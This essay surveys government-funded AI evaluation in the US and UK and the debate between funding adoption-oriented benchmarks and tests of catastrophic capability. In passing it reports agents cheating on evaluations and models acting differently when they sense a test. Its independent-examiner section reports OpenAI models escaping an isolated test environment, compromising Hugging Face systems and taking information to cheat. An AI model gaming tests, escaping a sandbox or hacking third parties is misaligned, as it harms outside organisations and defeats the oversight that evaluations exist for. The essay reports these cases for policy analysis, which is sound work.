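# Government-funded AI evaluation science: commercial benchmarking or measurement of catastrophic capability

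## What governments measure in AI and who does it

AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do, how reliably it does it and how it behaves. Developers test their own products, and governments also pay for testing, notably in the United States and Britain. The main American civilian body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce. NIST houses a centre that tests frontier models, the most capable current systems. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 to autumn 2026. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). American security agencies also run tests, some of them secret.

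Some government-funded AI evaluation helps companies sell AI and customers choose it, and some tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Both produce scores, and the same agency often does both, so it takes some care to tell which a given budget or programme pays for.

### What it takes to measure something

Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure something validly, repeatably and with a stated uncertainty. A bathroom scale is repeatable if someone steps on it three times in a minute and it reads 70.1, 70.3 and 70.2 kilograms. If it then reads 22 kilograms for a certified 20-kilogram weight, it needs calibrating. Its maker should also state an uncertainty, because on a scale good to within 200 grams, an overnight loss of 100 grams could be measurement error. Validity is about whether the scale measures what its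 owner wants to know. Even a perfect scale gives only a weight, which may not show whether a diet is improving the owner's health. For abstract qualities such as skill, the usual term is construct validity, or whether a test measures the quality its makers claim it does.

AI models pose problems on all of these points. A model may answer the same question differently on a second try. There is no reference model with a certified level of programming skill, comparable to the certified weights that standards laboratories keep. Part of the uncertainty can be calculated. Suppose a model solves 350 of 500 programming problems, or 70 percent. If the problems are a random sample of the work in question, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 66 to 74 percent. Another model that scores 72 percent on a similar set may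 therefore be no better.

The proviso about random samples matters a lot there, because test problems are rarely a random sample. NIST argued in AI 800-3 that evaluators get sounder statistics when they spell out the statistical model behind their analysis. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge" and introduced a draft guide open for comment until 31 March 2026.

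### Five tests of one model

If a company were about to release a model that can write and run code, five testers could examine it in the same week and write reports that hardly overlap.

A performance benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing how well systems do useful work. For example, a tester might give a model 500 programming problems, run the programs it writes and count those that work. In March 2026, NIST told its outside advisers that CAISI had run automated benchmarks in software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics (NIST, 2026). The scores help buyers choose between products and help officials compare American and Chinese models. A score is of little use if the problems and their answers were in the model's training data, so testers sometimes use sequestered data, which they withhold from developers. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform that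 grades models on exclusive data in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

An interoperability test checks whether a model and another firm's calendar, payment service or software can read each other's messages when connected. It does not measure the quality of the code. The tester checks the connection against an interoperability standard, a specification that lets products from different makers work together. If the products pass, a purchaser knows it can mix suppliers. Interoperability has become pressing with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks for users. NIST has an initiative meant to ensure that agents can interoperate.

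Conformity assessment means checking a product or process against a written standard. The assessor may never query the model. If the standard requires the company to document its training data, for example, the assessor checks the documents against each clause. The result affects whether a customer can accept the product under a contract, or whether a regulator or certifier will accept it. NIST has been preparing early texts, which it calls "zero drafts", for standards bodies to take over. They cover testing and the documentation of models and datasets. A company can meet every clause of such a standard while its model remains able to do serious harm, unless the standard requires a test for that.

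Testers look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as advanced hacking or helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They might give the coding model software with known flaws and ask it for an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI set tasks of this kind for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills. The timing mattered because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, by 27 July, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Results like these inform decisions about release, safeguards and which defenders should get a model early.

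A low score on such a test is harder to interpret than a low score on a performance benchmark. The model may lack the ability, or the tester may have failed to bring it out. Efforts to get the most out of a model are called elicitation, and they include better instructions, more attempts, extra tools and ways round the model's refusals. Biology and chemistry add a further difficulty because the concern is what a person could achieve with the model's help. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. In a simple study, one group uses the model, another uses ordinary resources, and researchers compare the results. NIST opened a draft guide to such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's official term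 for AI since September 2026.

The fifth tester studies propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it can do. The tester could give the coding model a nearly impossible problem, leave the answer file where the model can find it, and see whether it cheats. CAISI published research on how agents try to cheat on standardized evaluations to raise their scores, and UK AISI reported cheating in its own evaluations of frontier models in July 2026. Findings about propensity help people decide how much access to give an agent and how closely to watch it. A particular weakness of these tests is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when this happens, its test results are poor evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

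Cheating also makes the performance benchmark less accurate. If the model copied 50 of its 350 answers, its score of 70 percent overstates its skill and misleads buyers who rely on it. So even a tester with purely commercial aims has reason to study at least this propensity.

### Who does the testing

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) does the agency's general work on AI measurement. NIST says the programme aims to strengthen trust in AI, speed up innovation and adoption, and expand American preeminence, and that it builds on more than 40 years of related research. Much of the programme falls under testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), NIST's umbrella term for checking AI systems. ITL evaluates systems that generate text, images, video and code, and has a separate programme on the effects of AI in use. In August 2026 NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework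 for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for putting together evaluations across different fields.

The frontier-model centre, now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sits beside ITL, and its work is closer to national security. According to its NIST page, it leads the government's unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American with foreign models, looks for security flaws in them and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its remit therefore covers all five kinds of test. Developers give it access by voluntary agreement.

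Some tests require knowledge that a civilian laboratory does not have. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is right, for example, a tester needs to know the secret it might reveal. The centre chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which draws on experts from across the government. In March 2026 NIST listed the other members as the Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; the Departments of Homeland Security and War; and the National Institutes of Health.

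On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump expanded the NSA's role in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order called for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. In the terms set out above, this "benchmarking" is a dangerous-capability test, whatever the format of its tasks.

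UK AISI was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has focused on frontier models from the start. It replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, according to BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*. By the time it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, about two years after its founding, it had evaluated more than 30 frontier models. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

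### Three names for one American centre

The American centre has changed more. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the US government announced at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, a date taken from the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as CAISI, dropping "safety" from its title and adding "standards". The following month the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which assigned NIST more than 25 actions, ranging from building tests for national-security risks to measuring how much AI raises productivity.

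On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies are to use the new term in official documents and communications. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the term did not yet have a legal definition, and the president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one. By 16 October the centre was publishing as CAISSI. Its new name appears on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The guide covers what to do when AI systems under training or evaluation "do not act as intended or authorized".

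The centre's names are a poor indication of what it tests. It worked with its British counterpart both as AISI, when they tested a model before release, and as CAISI, when they tested Kimi K3 for hacking skills. The October guide, its first publication under its newest name, is about loss of control over AI agents, which is as much a safety subject as anything it worked on under its oldest name.

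The two institutes also belong to an international network, which has dropped "safety" from its name as well. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The network's founding *Mission Statement* listed research on the "risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems" among its priorities. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government announced this in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, described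 in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published in July, reports that they continued this work in Seoul.

### What the public money is for

The coding model example gives reasons both for and against using one of the five kinds of test in place of another. Writing a sound program and writing an exploit draw on overlapping skills, and a laboratory that can run 500 programming problems with reliable error bars can use the same staff, software and statistical methods to test hacking. But a buyer loses money when a benchmark overstates what a model can do, while a security official has more to fear from one that understates it. A benchmark of ordinary use also counts a refusal as a failure, whereas someone testing for danger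 has to consider what would happen if an attacker got past the refusal.

There are roughly four views on what governments should measure. Some people think public measurement should promote adoption, because trusted tests and common standards let useful technology spread and let the country that writes them lead. Others want the money to go directly to measuring catastrophic capabilities and propensities, which they expect to get too little attention if commercial demand sets the agenda. A third, more conciliatory view is that commercial measurement makes later risk testing easier, because it funds methods and trains people that both need. Finally, some worry that publicly funded performance benchmarks bring dangerous capabilities closer, because they speed up AI development by giving developers a clear target.

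## The case for measurement that serves adoption and standards

People who want public measurement to promote adoption start with the buyer. Suppose a hospital is choosing software to summarise patients' records. Three vendors quote accuracy figures, but they tested on different records and counted errors differently. The hospital can run its own trial, take a vendor's word or wait. If a trial costs $200,000 and 500 hospitals each run one, they spend $100 million to learn much the same thing. No hospital has much reason to pay for a test that the other 499 could use free of charge, and a vendor that paid for one would have a stake in the result. This is a fair economic argument for having a neutral public laboratory run the test.

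The White House made a related argument in its July 2025 Action Plan. According to an unofficial copy, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the bottleneck is "limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organisations. The White House partly blamed distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing its risks.

Technology companies add that common measures would make testing cheaper. TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, asked NIST for a library of standard metrics so that customers could compare vendors. It argued that developers could then write software to calculate the metrics automatically. NIST has found the same problem in deepfake detection, telling its advisers in March 2026 that forensic examiners have limited trust in the tools because nobody has benchmarked them openly. It planned to release test data and a benchmark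 that September, aiming to make both the tools and the examiners' methods fit for court.

### The mandate and the Action Plan

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (3 June 2025) set out CAISI's duties. CAISI was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI and for joint research, and would help companies develop voluntary standards. Abroad, it would guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and work with ITL to ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been passed off as national security, and promised that they would no longer limit innovators.

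The Action Plan followed seven weeks later. Under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", the White House made five recommendations:

- NIST should publish guidelines to help federal agencies test AI for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law.
- NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other science agencies should support the science of measuring AI models.
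- CAISI should bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.
- The Department of Energy and the NSF should invest in testbeds where researchers can try out AI in realistic settings, such as farming or healthcare, and turn prototypes into products.
- The Commerce Department should convene NIST's consortium of outside organisations to develop techniques and metrics that "promote the development of AI".

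Two of the five call for new measurement science, but neither specifies which qualities of a model to measure. The White House also suggested that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This fits the case for adoption, since a regulator with a reliable test may be able to approve a product it would otherwise delay.

In the plan, the White House also asked NIST to lead industry-specific efforts to develop national standards and measure how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. By March 2026 NIST was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity, and organising roundtables on barriers to adoption in healthcare, finance and education. It hoped the roundtables would produce a roadmap of CAISI evaluation projects, so reluctant buyers would help decide what CAISI tests. This is a sensible way to learn which tests would increase AI sales,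 but it is unlikely to identify dangers to people other than the buyers.

In the same presentation, NIST listed CAISI's five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The list omits biological and chemical weapons, although CAISI was assessing models for both.

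### How a zero draft becomes an international standard

Standards matter for exports because a foreign buyer or regulator can insist on them. If a standard matches the way American companies already test their products, those companies can sell abroad with little extra work. If it matches a competitor's methods, they may have to retest or redesign their products. Governments can also use technical standards as trade barriers, as Lane (2026) noted in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report produced under an agreement with NIST. In the Action Plan, the White House counted standards, along with hardware and models, as part of the "full AI technology stack" that it wanted allies to take from the United States. It also complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

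Private organisations, rather than the US government, lead the writing of these standards, and companies choose whether to follow them. NIST can supply a first text, or zero draft, and began a pilot project to do so in March 2025. Dunietz explained in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people with an interest in AI standards kept telling NIST that they needed some standards as soon as possible and that the work required a very wide range of expertise. These needs are hard to reconcile because consulting more people usually takes longer.

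For the draft on TEVV, the route is as follows:

1. NIST offers possible topics and asks the public which to pursue. It chose TEVV and the documentation of models and datasets from a list of four.
2. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it after more comments.
3. NIST submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee, led by the private sector, that represents the United States in this area.
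4. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose it as a new project to SC 42. This is the AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).
5. If SC 42 accepts the project, participants from the member countries settle the text by consensus.

NIST gives up control at the third step. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the agency does not expect to maintain the document after that, and its say in the final text will be about the same as that of anyone else who contributes through a national body. Either committee can turn the proposal down, and SC 42 can rewrite it. Supporters of industry-led standards can reasonably see this as an advantage, because companies are more likely to follow a standard they helped write. But it also means that public money pays for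 an opening proposal with no guarantee about what the final standard will require.

The process has not been especially fast so far. On 30 July 2026, nearly seventeen months after the project began, NIST had a first full draft on documentation, open for comment until 16 September, but the TEVV text was still an outline.

The outline is mostly about concepts. NIST uses evaluation as the general term for determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. The hospital's software could pass verification because it produces summaries in the required format, but fail validation because doctors need information that the format leaves out. Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. NIST also cautioned that many findings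 about AI will be probabilistic, and that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, is generally infeasible for large models.

NIST decided against prescribing particular methods because the field is changing too quickly. A standard that follows this approach would help the hospital and its vendors understand one another, but it would not give them the common test that the economic argument requires. In its letter, the industry association TechNet praised NIST for avoiding prescriptive methods and also asked for mathematically defined metrics. These positions are compatible because TechNet wanted a list that companies could choose from, but vendors who choose different metrics will again be hard to compare.

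The benefits of AI standards are also unclear. Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring whether developing standards increases innovation or trust. An earlier version of Lane's report, *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2024), quotes NIST's observation that most standards bodies do not track what happens to a standard after they finish it.

### The four stages of a TEVV-Athlon

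NIST offered more practical help in August 2026 with AI 200-2, its draft of the TEVV-Athlon framework, which was open for comment until 6 October. The framework is a method for designing an evaluation, and it leaves the choice of tests to the organisation. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, named its four stages. Here is how the hospital might go through them:

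1. **Articulate and organize.** The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. The hospital wants to know whether the software saves doctors time without leaving out facts that affect treatment.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and how. The hospital defines a serious omission, selects a sample of records and plans a trial on two wards.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests and collects the data.
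4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It interprets the results to support a decision. The hospital may conclude that the software works well for short stays but that it has too little evidence about intensive care.

The finished assessment, called a "TEVV-Athlon", consists of "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the qualities the organisation wants to measure. NIST intends the method to work for systems as different as statistical models and AI agents.

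Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, liked the draft because it does not give companies a checklist of tests. In his experience, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. He also pointed to NIST's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. A vendor that tunes its software to a benchmark may raise its score without making the product better for the hospital. NIST therefore recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use.

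This advice is sound, but it weakens the claim that shared tests save money. If 500 hospitals each build a TEVV-Athlon, they share a procedure, but each still pays for its own trial, and their results may not be comparable. The platform that NIST launched in July 2026, which scores models on data that only NIST holds, is closer to a test that one body runs for everyone.

### AI agents, federal buyers and confidential data

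CAISI applied the same reasoning to agents on 17 February 2026, in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. An agent that manages someone's email and shops for them has to deal with many companies' systems. NIST argued that if people cannot rely on agents, or if agents cannot work with other systems, the market could fragment and see "stunted adoption". Under the initiative, NIST will help industry develop agent standards and lead in international standards bodies, support community-maintained open-source protocols, and advance research on agents' security and identity.

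A buyer's concerns come closest to those of a security agency in the research on security. A company will hesitate to give an AI agent access to its email if a stranger's message can take control of the agent. CAISI had already built a simulated office suite, with thousands of realistic files, to test for this kind of hijacking. NIST, however, said the new research was meant to enable new uses and promote "trusted adoption".

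The government is a large buyer too. On 18 March 2026 CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for federal agencies. The agreement concerns USAi, a secure platform where agencies can try out and adopt generative AI. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help the GSA and other agencies measure performance, security and functionality in their everyday work. The GSA expected CAISI to provide tools and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and the two agencies planned to write guidelines and checklists for others. The GSA said agencies would avoid duplicating one another's work and spend less.

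Bordoloi's *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026 and that the GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. These figures give some support to the view that shared services spread AI, but they do not show that agencies choose better products. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit as of 27 August, found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's published evaluations in purchasing or other decisions. It also cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

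The parties to a shared test may also be unwilling or unable to share what it requires. The hospital cannot hand over its patients' records, the vendor wants to protect its model, and a tester who reveals the benchmark risks spoiling it. CAISI agreed on 27 March 2026 to study this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for computing on data held by separate organisations. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the partners will look for ways to run rigorous evaluations while the data, models or benchmarks stay confidential. NIST gave productivity gains as an example of what such evaluations might measure. It also gave national security as one reason for keeping material confidential, so a successful method could be useful beyond commerce.

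### Security tests in the same documents

The official documents set out security aims as well as commercial ones. Four of the six tasks that the U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI in June 2025 involve evaluations. CAISI was to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, focusing on "demonstrable risks", and to compare American and foreign models. It was also to look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems and work with defence and intelligence agencies on methods. The mandate is narrower on propensity, mentioning "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' AI.

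The White House likewise put national-security evaluations in a separate part of the Action Plan. It asked CAISI to test frontier models with their developers for risks including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It reasoned that because the United States leads in AI, foreign adversaries will soon have models with the same dangers as current American ones. It also wanted federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for this work and keep the tests up to date.

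The White House also asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), CAISI and the NSF to advance interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and methods for controlling AI systems. Many people would call this safety research. The White House's main argument for it was that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake, and that understanding them better would let the country use them more fully. On this view, safety and adoption need not compete, because an armed force is a buyer with unusually strict requirements.

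The argument about buyers' trust is perhaps the most persuasive part of the case. It works best for failures that would hurt the buyer, such as an agent that leaks a company's files or a military system that misidentifies a target. It does little to support testing whether a model that serves its customers perfectly would also help a stranger make a pathogen. The mandate and the plan call for such tests, but on grounds of national security.

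### Who can afford to attend

Critics of voluntary consensus object that it favours those who can afford to take part. Committee members may have to follow a text through months or years of meetings. A large technology company can pay an employee to do this, while a patients' group or a small laboratory often cannot. In her 2024 paper Lane raised a statistical problem, that firms that help develop standards may differ systematically from firms that do not. Companies that helped write the LEED standards for green buildings, for instance, were probably unusual to begin with, so comparing them with other companies would exaggerate what the standards achieved. But if participants are unusual, they may also write standards that suit companies like themselves.

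NIST accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that AI standards need many kinds of expertise that standards committees usually lack, including the perspectives of people affected by AI. It replies that zero drafts make it easier to contribute. Anyone can email a comment, and outside organisations can host sessions where NIST staff listen to their members. NIST then works the comments into a detailed text before the formal process starts, so people can influence a standard without sitting on a committee.

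The comments on the TEVV outline give some idea of who takes up the offer. TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce both wrote on 12 September 2025, NIST's deadline for comments to inform its first full draft. In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, Richards (2025) made eight recommendations for the Chamber, all of which also appear in TechNet's letter. The two groups did not ask for easy tests. Both wanted NIST to move adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, from an appendix into the main text. Both also wanted more guidance on AI agents and continued monitoring after release. Neither asked for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

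NIST's reply is a good one while NIST is writing the draft. Once the draft reaches INCITS/AI and SC 42, a group that only had the resources to send an email may have no representative there to defend the wording it proposed. NIST cannot promise to defend that wording for the group, because by then NIST will have no more say than any other contributor.

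## The case for paying directly to measure catastrophic capability

People who want governments to pay directly for tests of catastrophic capability start from the lack of buyers for them. Hospitals want someone to measure how accurate their software is, even if each would rather another hospital paid, but hardly any buyer wants a test of whether the same model could help make a pathogen. The people who would suffer in an outbreak are mostly not the developer's customers, and they have no practical way to buy a test together.

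### Harm to people outside the sale

An invented example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an outbreak that costs the world $500 billion, which is an expected loss of $500 million. If a $20 million test led to safeguards that halved the chance, it would save the public $250 million on average. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that in court. Its expected loss is at most $10 million, so the safeguards would save it at most $5 million, which by itself doesn't justify buying the test.

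Nobody has a trustworthy figure to replace the 1 in 1,000. Developers also have other reasons to look for dangers, including their reputations, and they do test for them. On this argument, therefore, companies will do too little testing rather than none.

IFP, a Washington think tank, argued that the government needs a team able "to produce answers the market won't". Its staffing plan for CAISI assigns few people to general capability tests, because companies already do those well, and more to questions such as whether a model gives real help with bioweapons. Senators made a similar argument about hacking in a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published on 17 November. AI had just uncovered decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, and the senators wrote that the country could not leave individual companies to solve "a problem that spans the entire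 digital economy".

### Who picks the examiner

Developers know their models best, but they also lose money if a test goes badly. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh pointed out that drug companies cannot certify their own medicines and that credible crash-test results come from independent testers. They wrote that claims about AI safety still rely "entirely" on tests by developers or by vendors that developers choose. This is a slight exaggeration, since government institutes also test models, but American developers decide whether the government sees a model before its release.

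OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that the models used a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, investigated. CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, later told Congress that OpenAI had invited it to do so. METR is allowed to publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but non-disclosure agreements restrict what its researchers can say about the rest.

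Independence requires only that the developer does not choose or control the examiner, so the taxpayer need not pay. The clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh proposed would be a federal body financed by fees from companies that opt in. It would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that industry and the administration might soon converge on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

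Public employees can also come under pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked officials at CAISSI to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared the centre might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

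### Secret knowledge and slow preparation

The argument for government testers is stronger when the tester must know secrets that no company can buy, as with nuclear weapons. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* that the national laboratories and experts in biodefence and nuclear security must lead the testing. IFP likewise expected CAISI to develop its weapons tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security.

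Governments have much less of a monopoly in hacking. The private testing lab Irregular released a benchmark in June 2026 that covers tasks such as running code on someone else's machine and reaching a restricted network, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). So secrecy is a strong reason for the state to run the nuclear tests itself, but a weaker reason for it to run the cyber tests, which cover the risk that most worried Congress in 2026.

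Supporters of direct funding also argue that the work has to start before the danger arrives. IFP cites the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. By IFP's account, the government had over a year of warning. Even so, the White House set up a task force in the days after release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA, whose job is to defend critical infrastructure, still lacked access to Mythos.

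More money would not have fixed this quickly. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that it is hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Some of the testing methods also do not exist yet. IFP described testing for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a model misbehave, as an open research problem.

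IFP's plan is less convincing on maintaining the tests. IFP assumed that the tests could run for many years before needing major updates, so CAISI could hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work later. But Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which Axios quoted, warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", meaning that models soon score close to the maximum. If Stanford is right, tests that a government builds and then leaves alone will soon be obsolete. This favours a permanent team, but it also makes the work more expensive than IFP's reasoning implies.

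*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) similarly argued that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. Taylor, who established the American centre at NIST and now runs an AI company, called for standardised tests that are open to the public and for checks based on formal reasoning.

### Requests to Congress and the White House

In the autumn of 2026 several groups turned these arguments into demands. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the Senate's leaders calling for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. Five days later the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, published *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (Fuelle and Pan, 2026), which argued that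 frontier AI was exposing the limits of current testing systems and of how the United States governs emerging risks.

The most detailed request came from Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity. On 13 October they wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the White House task force on AI. According to CyberScoop and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for:

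- a budget and technical staff that let CAISSI keep pace with frontier models;
- measurable standards for AI safety and security, including the security of the places where developers train and test models;
- federal testing at CAISSI, the Department of Energy and the national laboratories;
- further testing by universities, independent researchers and qualified private companies.

The senators' list of things to test includes cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also includes escapes from test environments and other rule-breaking by models acting on their own, which are matters of propensity. CAISI's 2025 mandate covered such behaviour only in adversaries' AI, so looking for it in American models too may be the letter's largest substantive change.

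IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the Action Plan asks of it in this area. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, guessed that the figure would be closer to $100 million, although his own bill provided $20 million. IFP's estimate also covers work on international standards and coordination with industry, so even a budget that advocates justify by pointing to the dangers of AI would pay for some commercial work.

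Advocates also use the commercial argument to win votes. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, members of the House asked for more money for NIST and CAISI to support "American innovation and competitiveness". This is probably good politics, but Congress will have little reason to complain if the agencies then spend the money on measuring competitiveness.

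### Why OpenAI wants a stronger tester

One of the companies the government would test has also asked for more testing. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in early June, proposed strengthening CAISI as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders the same week, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that he wanted more money for the Commerce Department's testing and more specialists in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also urged Congress not to make developers get federal approval before releasing a model.

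A developer has reasons to want this combination. It gets taxpayer-funded advice from people with security clearances. A good result from a government laboratory is likely to reassure customers more than the company's own report, and a bad one does not automatically stop a launch. A strong federal tester also helps the case against different rules in every state. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argued that no state can fully replicate the expertise and access that frontier testing needs, and called for a single national regime.

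These motives don't make the request a bad one, but they do suggest that a developer will be more eager to fund the examiner than to give it power. OpenAI's position shifted in September 2026, however, when it asked Congress for "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. How much OpenAI conceded depends on who would decide whether a model had passed.

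### Are the threats speculative?

Sceptics can object that nobody has yet used AI to cause a catastrophe, and that public money should go to problems people already have. The Commerce Department's instruction to CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" reflects this concern.

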